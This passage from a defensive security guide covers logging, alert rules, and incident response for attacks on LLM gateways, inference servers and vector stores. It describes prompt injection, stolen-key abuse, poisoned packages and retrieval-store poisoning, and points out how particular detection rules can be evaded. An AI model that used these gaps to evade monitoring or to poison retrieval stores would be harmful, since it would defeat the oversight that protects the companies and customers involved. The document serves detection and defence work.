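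Stored text from prompts and responses is more useful for investigating some attacks than others. Microsoft could reconstruct the LiteLLM takeover from process and network records, but Wiz's evidence for blind prompt injection was weaker without the prompts. Stored text can also help a company work out whose personal data a thief saw in a stolen conversation.

The main danger is that an intruder who reaches the log gets months of past conversations as well as current ones. Those conversations can include passwords that employees pasted into prompts and customer records that tools returned. Datadog's *Bedrock model invocation logging should be enabled* warns against keeping these logs in public storage. Even if a company doesn't store prompts centrally, copies can remain elsewhere. Red Canary notes that Claude Code and Google's Gemini command-line agent keep prompt histories in files on developers'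 computers.

Full logging can take a lot of storage for agents, because they resend their history at every step and the log stores it each time. In the earlier example of 85,000 requests a day, with 52,000 tokens each and about four bytes per token, full logging takes nearly 18 GB a day. The basic fields alone would take 85 MB a day at 1 KB per request.

There are several ways to keep less text.

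| Method | What remains useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Finding exact copies of a known prompt | One changed character gives a different hash |
| Redaction | Most of the conversation | Misses secrets written in ordinary words |
| Sampling | Patterns in heavy abuse | Probably misses a single malicious request |
| Short retention | Complete text of recent requests | Nothing left if discovery comes late |

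An ordinary hash does little to protect short or predictable text, because a thief can hash likely guesses and compare the results. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this if the company stores the key separately from the log. LiteLLM's redaction masks text that looks like a known kind of key. This is a sensible minimum, but it may miss a customer's name or a password such as "blue kettle".

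For random sampling, the chance of recording at least one of *n* malicious requests is:

P(at least one recorded) = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

A company that records a 1 per cent sample of its requests has a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one of 300 requests by a thief, but only a 1 per cent chance of recording a single injected prompt. Sampling is much more useful against LLMjacking than against prompt injection. Recording every request that leads to a payment or an outgoing file would be a better use of the same storage.

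Short retention is the best of these methods for investigating injection, if the SOC notices the attack before the records are deleted. The thief at TiDB Cloud copied data over four weeks, so two weeks of logs would have covered at most half of that period. LiteLLM can delete records after a set time, and the SOC must be able to suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an attack. If prompt storage was off until then, turning it on records only new requests.

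Most companies can reasonably keep the basic fields for a year and redacted text for a few weeks. OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems store text outside the main telemetry system and put only a reference in the trace. Analysts can then search everyday records without needing permission to read conversations. LiteLLM lets an operator exclude specific keys or teams from prompt storage, which would suit a legal or medical department.

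Official guidance supports logging but leaves many of the details to the operator. The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, requires operators to log system and user actions for investigations. It also asks developers to record changes to system prompts, but doesn't require operators to store every user's full prompts. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. A company with such a system needs to check which log fields the rule covers before deleting any sooner.

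## Turning the records into alerts and a response

An alert rule compares new records with something the SOC already knows, such as an attacker's address or a key's normal use. That comparison determines which attacks the rule can catch.

### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule uses a list of addresses and files from earlier attacks.

```
if a connection goes to an address on the known-attacker list
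or a program's hash is on the known-malware list
then alert
```

A match is usually reliable, and it identifies the campaign the analyst should read about. But the rule can't protect the first victim, and attackers can easily change their addresses and files. *LiteLLM / TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack Indicators* (Poudel, 2026) gives four patterns from the poisoned LiteLLM packages, any of which triggers an alert. Two of them would fail if the attackers renamed the archive that carried the stolen data.

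Conditions meant to reduce false alarms can also exclude real attacks. Microsoft publishes a search for the addresses used against LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra, but the search covers only connections made by shells, Python and a few other tools. It would probably miss the renamed miner on the Kestra server, even though the mining pool's address is among those listed.

A rule against forbidden behaviour doesn't depend on knowing the attacker. It describes something a healthy service has no reason to do.

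```
if the parent program is the model gateway
and the new program is a shell, downloader or script interpreter
and its full command is not on the approved list
then alert
```

Wiz recommends this approach because it works whichever flaw the attacker used to get in. Gateways that run local tool servers need the approved list, which has to contain full commands because many tool servers run on Python and an intruder can use Python too. The rule misses any attack that doesn't start a program, such as the SQL injection in LiteLLM's login check.

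Each request a thief makes with a stolen key can look normal, so a baseline rule compares the key's current use with its past use.

```
normal = median of the key's daily tokens over the last 28 days
if the key's tokens so far today > 3 × normal
then alert
```

Suppose a key normally uses 2 million tokens a day. A thief running an agent at 52,000 tokens per request would pass the 6-million-token threshold within 116 requests. Sysdig recorded about 61,000 Bedrock requests in one three-hour period on 11 July 2024, and at that rate 116 requests would take about 20 seconds.

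A thief could use 4 million tokens a day on top of the normal 2 million without triggering the alert. At the early-2026 prices used earlier, that costs the victim only about $23 a day. But after 15 days the median would rise to 6 million and the threshold to 18 million. Comparing use with a fixed limit that the key's owner has approved prevents this drift. A new key has no history to compare against. Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services*, a baseline alert for runaway spending, has a 14-day activation period, so a company needs a firm spending cap in the meantime.

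Decoys avoid the problem of defining normal use, because nobody has a reason to touch them.

```
if anyone presents the decoy key
or anyone reads the decoy document
then alert
```

A decoy document in a vector store is safest in a separate collection that no application searches, because an innocent question could otherwise retrieve it. A separate collection also makes the alert possible in Qdrant, whose audit log records the collection searched but not the documents returned. Backup jobs will read the collection, so the alert needs an exception for them. A decoy key inside the document adds a second chance of detection, because a thief who copies the disk without querying the database may still try the key. Decoys do not detect attackers who take only the data they came for.

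### How Microsoft's searches combine signals

Microsoft published ten searches with its account of the three intrusions. The main one matches an event only if it meets three conditions: the parent program's command line mentions LiteLLM, RAGFlow or Kestra; the new program is one of seven shells, downloaders and Python interpreters; and the new program's command refers to secrets, database access, downloading or encoded text.

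Each condition alone would produce many false alarms. Kestra routinely starts shells, administrators use Python to reach databases, and much legitimate software encodes text. Far fewer harmless events meet all three conditions.

But the search looks only at the immediate parent. If an intruder gets a shell from the gateway and then types commands into it, the parent of those commands is the shell, not the gateway. When Elastic's endpoint software raises an alert about a program, an Elastic rule checks all the program's recorded ancestors for an AI tool.

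Another of Microsoft's searches matches any common tool whose command line names the file containing the gateway's environment variables, whichever process started the tool. This would catch a later command in the intruder's shell. But the search checks only the command line, so it could miss a script saved to disk that opens the same file.

Microsoft advises analysts to give most weight to results that combine a gateway parent, access to secrets and an outgoing connection. None of the ten searches combines all three automatically, because nine read process records and one reads network records. Even the combined search for triage attaches only one reason to each result, so a command that matches two reasons looks no more serious than one that matches a single reason. A SOC could join the process and network records itself.

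```
on one machine, within 10 minutes:
  A = the gateway or a descendant starts an unapproved program
  B = that program reads the gateway's secrets
  C = that program contacts an unapproved address
if A, then open a case
if A and (B or C), then call the analyst on duty
```

Red Canary also recommends chaining activities within short time windows, because agents behave too variably for rigid rules about single events. The chain shouldn't replace simpler alerts, because the hidden code in RAGFlow ran inside the server's own process and would never have met condition A. An unapproved connection from the application itself therefore needs its own rule.

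### What the public rules cover

Ready-made rules are most plentiful for models that a cloud provider hosts. GuardDuty, AWS's paid threat-detection service, can read model requests that the customer's own logs leave out by default. Its AI Protection feature compares model use with a baseline for each identity or account, according to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*. The feature became generally available on 14 July 2026, according to Classmethod's *Amazon GuardDutyの新機能「AI Protection」を有効化してAIワークロードの脅威検知を試してみた* (2026). It sets up its own feed of the records it needs.

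According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, each finding names the AWS identity that called the model. If a company sends all its traffic through one gateway with one AWS identity, the finding can't show which team's virtual key the thief used. The SOC has to look that up in the gateway's records.

On Azure, Microsoft raises alerts when someone reaches an AI service through the anonymising network Tor or from an IP address linked to other attacks. It also flags repeated requests that seem designed to run up a bill. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research programme, rates the Tor alert as only "partial" detection of attackers who hide behind a chain of proxies. A thief can avoid the Tor alert by connecting through an ordinary rented server.

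Elastic's *Update v8.19.26* added at least 15 rules for Amazon Bedrock. One alerts when someone uses a long-term key to list the available models and then uses a model within 15 minutes, as many LLMjackers do. It would miss a thief who waits 20 minutes between the two steps. Another alerts the first time an identity changes a Bedrock knowledge base, AWS's managed retrieval store. It should catch a stranger with a stolen administrator key, but not an attacker who takes over the loading job, because that job changes the store regularly. A third alerts when someone disables or redirects the prompt log, which many of Elastic's other Bedrock rules depend on.

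Elastic's rule for rapid, repeated requests to one model is meant to catch membership inference, in which an attacker sends many similar queries to work out whether a particular record was in the model's training data. Elastic acknowledges that the rule's fixed threshold catches only the "loud variant", and that an attacker who spreads the queries over time or over several keys will avoid it.

Coverage of self-hosted software is much thinner. Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* (2026) alerts when Ollama accepts a connection on its usual port from outside the private address ranges. This is a sound check for accidental exposure, but it can fail if the server uses another port or if a proxy forwards outside requests from a private address. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* monitors programs such as Ollama for access to files containing passwords and keys.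 Most theft involves reading such files, but on Linux the rule detects only their creation, according to detection.fyi, an index of public rules.

Splunk's *Analytics Story* for Ollama lists eight detections, all of which use a single server log. Detection names can be misleading. For example, *Ollama Suspicious Prompt Injection Jailbreak* fires on requests that take more than 30 seconds, so it would flag a long, harmless answer on a slow machine and miss a short malicious prompt. Splunk's *Analytics Story* for MCP has five detections, four of which are searches for an analyst to run and interpret.

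Soto's *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head* describes a Splunk add-on that puts records from the gateways LiteLLM and Bifrost into a common format. The add-on labels errors, high token use, retries and activity outside working hours. These labels can help find a stolen virtual key, but a SOC still has to turn them into alerts.

Sigma is an open format for detection rules that tools can convert into searches for different security products. SigmaHQ's *Release r2026-04-01* (2026) has two LiteLLM rules, both for the poisoned packages. UMBRASEC (2026) published an experimental Sigma rule that detects a LiteLLM gateway starting a shell or downloader. Wazuh, which makes open-source security software, has published a detection for one of the Langflow flaws.

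| Layer | Examples of public rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted models | AWS, Microsoft and Elastic | One shared identity can hide the real caller |
| Model gateway | Microsoft and UMBRASEC for new programs; Soto for usage | Login bypasses and key theft that start no program |
| Inference server | Elastic and Splunk for Ollama | vLLM and SGLang; corrupted answers |
| Orchestration layer | Wazuh for Langflow; Microsoft for Kestra and RAGFlow | Unreviewed workflow changes; access to the Docker socket |
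| Tool servers | Splunk | Few automatic alerts |
| Vector store | Elastic for Bedrock knowledge bases | Self-hosted ChromaDB, Milvus and Qdrant |

The gap at the vector store is the most serious, because damage there is hard to detect by other means. Lammerts's draft rule covers only one of ChromaDB's flaws. General rules for web servers don't fill the gaps either. Elastic's *Update v8.19.27* includes a rule for SQL injection, but it searches web addresses, and the LiteLLM attack put its SQL in the header that carries the key.

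### Why most alerts can be false

A rule with impressive accuracy can still bury its analysts in false alarms if attacks are rare. Let *M* be the number of malicious requests, *H* the number of harmless ones, *d* the share of malicious requests the rule detects, and *f* the share of harmless requests it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are real is:

true share = *M* × *d* / (*M* × *d* + *H* × *f*)

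Suppose a company handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A usage rule detects 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It produces 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts are real. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 105 analysts working eight-hour days.

Now suppose the company also has an address rule, which flags requests from unfamiliar networks. It detects 80 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of harmless ones. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, requiring both leaves:

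true alerts: 95 × 0.80 = 76

false alerts: 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1

About 99 per cent of the alerts are now real, but the company misses 24 attacks instead of five. It therefore makes sense to keep the usage rule's other alerts for a slower review.

In practice, the rules' mistakes are often related. When a company moves an application to a new cloud region, its requests come from unfamiliar addresses, and its token use may jump as it reprocesses old work. Both rules would then flag the same harmless requests. The address rule wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 10 million daily requests. In the worst case, all 1,000 are among the 10,000 that the usage rule has already flagged.

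| Overlap between the mistakes | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 76 | 1 | 99% |
| Half of the address rule's mistakes | 76 | 500 | 13% |
| All of the address rule's mistakes | 76 | 1,000 | 7% |

The overlap hardly affects the number of true alerts, which must be between 75 and 80 at these detection rates. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the number of false alerts. A SOC can estimate the overlap among these by sampling the usage rule's false alerts and counting how many the address rule also flagged.

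Microsoft argues in a post on hunting for AI abuse that correlation matters more than new telemetry. This is true if the correlated records come from different sources. Microsoft's searches for LiteLLM secrets and for Python database access both read command lines, so one maintenance script that connects to LiteLLM's database could trigger both. A match in the firewall log would add more evidence than a second match on the same command line.

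Grouping alerts by key can help as much as adding a second rule. Suppose the 10,000 false alerts are spread evenly over 1,000 keys, and all 100 malicious requests use one stolen key. Most keys have about ten alerts a day, and the stolen one has about 105. An analyst can check that key first and ignore thousands of single requests. Grouping works less well if a few busy applications cause most of the false alerts, or if the thief spreads the requests over many keys.

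Some SOCs also use a language model to sort alerts. Elastic's *LLM-Based Curl Activity Triage* first filters uses of curl, a common download tool, with fixed conditions, and a model then judges the rest. Elastic treats the verdict as advice that an analyst should verify. The model's judgement isn't independent of the filter, since both examine the same events. An attacker also writes part of the text the model reads. Elastic's security team prefers to close well-understood false alarms with ordinary code and use the model only for ambiguous cases.

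### Measuring a rule before relying on it

The publishers of these rules say little about how often the rules produce false positives. Microsoft marks its main search "Low-FP" (few false positives) and Elastic labels its Ollama rule "Noise: Low", but neither gives an error rate. Poudel lists the false positives of the LiteLLM package rule as "Unknown". The labels still help a SOC decide which rules to try first, since Elastic labels another rule, *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints*, "Noise: High".

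Public rules need correction in use. SigmaHQ's April release fixed 23 existing rules, mostly by adding exceptions for legitimate software. Researchers have measured some poisoning detectors on public test stores, where CleanBase, for example, flagged 1.9 per cent of harmless passages. A company's own documents and traffic could give quite different results.

A SOC can measure false alarms by running a new rule over a month of old records before switching on its alerts. To measure detection, it has to simulate attacks on a test copy of the service. Small tests can mislead. If a rule catches all 20 simulated attacks, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level:

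lowest plausible rate = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

The simulations also need some variety. Twenty copies of Microsoft's LiteLLM case would show only that the rule catches that case.

### Responding to a compromised gateway

The SOC first has to cut off the intruder's access to the machine while preserving the evidence on it. It can do both by blocking all of the gateway's network connections except one for the investigators. Switching the machine off would erase its memory, which could hold the only copy of the malware. Wiz's honeypots, for example, recorded a miner that deleted its own files while running.

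Containers make this harder. Kubernetes can restart a container that stops answering health checks, and an isolated gateway may well stop answering them. The SOC should turn off automatic restarts and deletion before it cuts the gateway's connections.

Someone else can cancel the provider keys at the same time, because this is done at the provider and doesn't change anything on the gateway. Waiting for a full copy of memory could cost thousands of dollars if a thief is already using the keys elsewhere.

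The investigators then copy the memory, the list of running programs, the open connections and the disk. They also save the gateway's database and suspend log deletion at the model providers, the cloud account and the firewall. The memory copy contains working secrets, so it needs the same protection as the keys.

The order in which the company replaces keys matters because some credentials can create others. If the company cancels a provider key but leaves the intruder with an administrator's account, the intruder can issue another key.

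| Order | Credential | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Administrator accounts and the gateway's cloud permissions | Cancel at once and end active sessions |
| 2 | Provider keys | Cancel at once; look for extra keys the intruder created |
| 3 | Database password and gateway master key | Replace while building the new gateway |
| 4 | Passwords for tool servers and connected systems | Cancel if the gateway could read them; replace on the new gateway |
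| 5 | Virtual keys | Issue new ones from the new gateway |

Replacement credentials should not go into the old gateway, because hidden code like that in RAGFlow could capture them. Spreading the credential changes over several days would repeat Aqua's mistake with Trivy.

The same rules apply to a machine that ran one of the poisoned packages. Datadog Security Labs advises assuming that all of the machine's credentials were exposed.

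Next the SOC finds out what the intruder did with the keys. It checks each key's use in the logs of the service that accepted it, from the earliest possible date of the break-in until the key was cancelled. A provider's log may show unfamiliar requests or newly enabled models. A tool server's log may show that someone read customer records, which could create a legal duty to report. Failed attempts to use a cancelled key are also worth an alert, because they show that a thief still has the key and reveal where the requests come from.

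Finally, the company rebuilds the gateway from a clean image with a fixed version of the software. It inspects the old database before restoring it. LiteLLM can store settings for local tool servers there, including the commands that start them, so restoring the database could make the gateway run the intruder's program again. Virtual keys the intruder added or model addresses they changed could also survive the restore.

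### Responding to a poisoned store

When a vector store has been poisoned, the urgent task is to stop agents from acting on false passages. The SOC first blocks all writes to the store, including new agent memories, and then excludes the suspect passages from searches. Deleting them immediately would destroy evidence, including wording that an investigator may need to find other false passages. If nobody knows which passages are false, the agents can temporarily use an older copy of the store.

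The investigators save a snapshot of the current collection, the database logs, the provenance records and any stored prompts that contain the bad passages. They also have to find out how the text got in, because a false document in a supplier's folder calls for a different response from a stolen database key. If a key was stolen, the company has to cancel it before allowing writing again. If the attacker ran code on the database server, the company also has to treat that server like a compromised gateway.

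Investigators then look for other planted text, starting with everything the same account or source added. They also assess the damage, and if the traces include document numbers, they can see which answers used the bad passages and which tools the agent called afterwards. After correcting the refund policy in the store, somebody still has to contact the customers the agent misinformed last week or review the payments.

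Rolling back to an older snapshot is quick, but it removes legitimate changes made since then. Suppose the first false passage arrived on 3 May and the company discovered it on 20 May. A snapshot from 2 May is probably clean, but the company has to reload 18 days of genuine documents. A snapshot from 10 May would leave fewer documents to reload, but it would also restore the false passage.

The SOC also needs to check the reloaded files, because a poisoned original will produce the same poisoned passage, and agent memories, which may hold reworded copies of the false statement. Before reopening the store, the SOC can repeat the questions that produced the bad answers and check both the new answers and the passages retrieved for them.

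### When cutting off an agent does harm

Isolating a system can do more damage than the attack. A gateway serves every application in the company, so disconnecting it over one team's stolen key cuts off every other team's applications too. Isolation can also interrupt an agent mid-task. If the purchasing agent has sent a payment but not yet recorded it, stopping the agent leaves the accounts wrong, and restarting it could pay the supplier twice.

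To isolate an exposed Ollama server, Elastic suggests either changing Ollama's address setting or adding a firewall rule. Changing the setting requires a restart, which clears the program's memory. A firewall rule leaves the program running and can block unknown clients while letting known applications connect.

A simple comparison helps decide which alerts should trigger an automatic cut-off. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *L* the loss before a person could respond and *C* the cost of the interruption. If cutting off the service would prevent the whole loss, it is worth doing when:

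*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a thief could spend $25,000 before anyone responds, and an interruption costs $5,000. If the two rules are independent, 99 per cent of alerts are real and the expected loss from waiting is nearly $25,000 per alert, so an automatic cut-off makes sense. If all the address rule's mistakes overlap with the usage rule's, only 7 per cent of alerts are real. The expected loss from waiting then falls to about $1,800, less than the cost of an interruption, so the company would do better to have someone check first. This calculation leaves out harm that is hard to price, such as a missed medical message or a leak of personal data.

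An attacker could also exploit an automatic cut-off by learning which requests disconnect the agent and sending one whenever they want to stop the service.

Most companies therefore need measures between doing nothing and disconnecting everything. The SOC can cancel one virtual key, lower its spending limit, or withdraw the tools that send money and files while leaving the agent able to answer questions. It can also have a person approve each payment until the investigation ends. These measures are too weak against an intruder who can run code on the gateway, because that intruder could bypass the gateway's limits. In that case the company has to isolate the gateway and move essential applications to a clean standby gateway with different keys.

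Before an agent resumes work, someone should check its unfinished tasks against the records of the systems it was using. For example, a bank's records show whether a payment went through, even if the agent's own history stops just before the payment.
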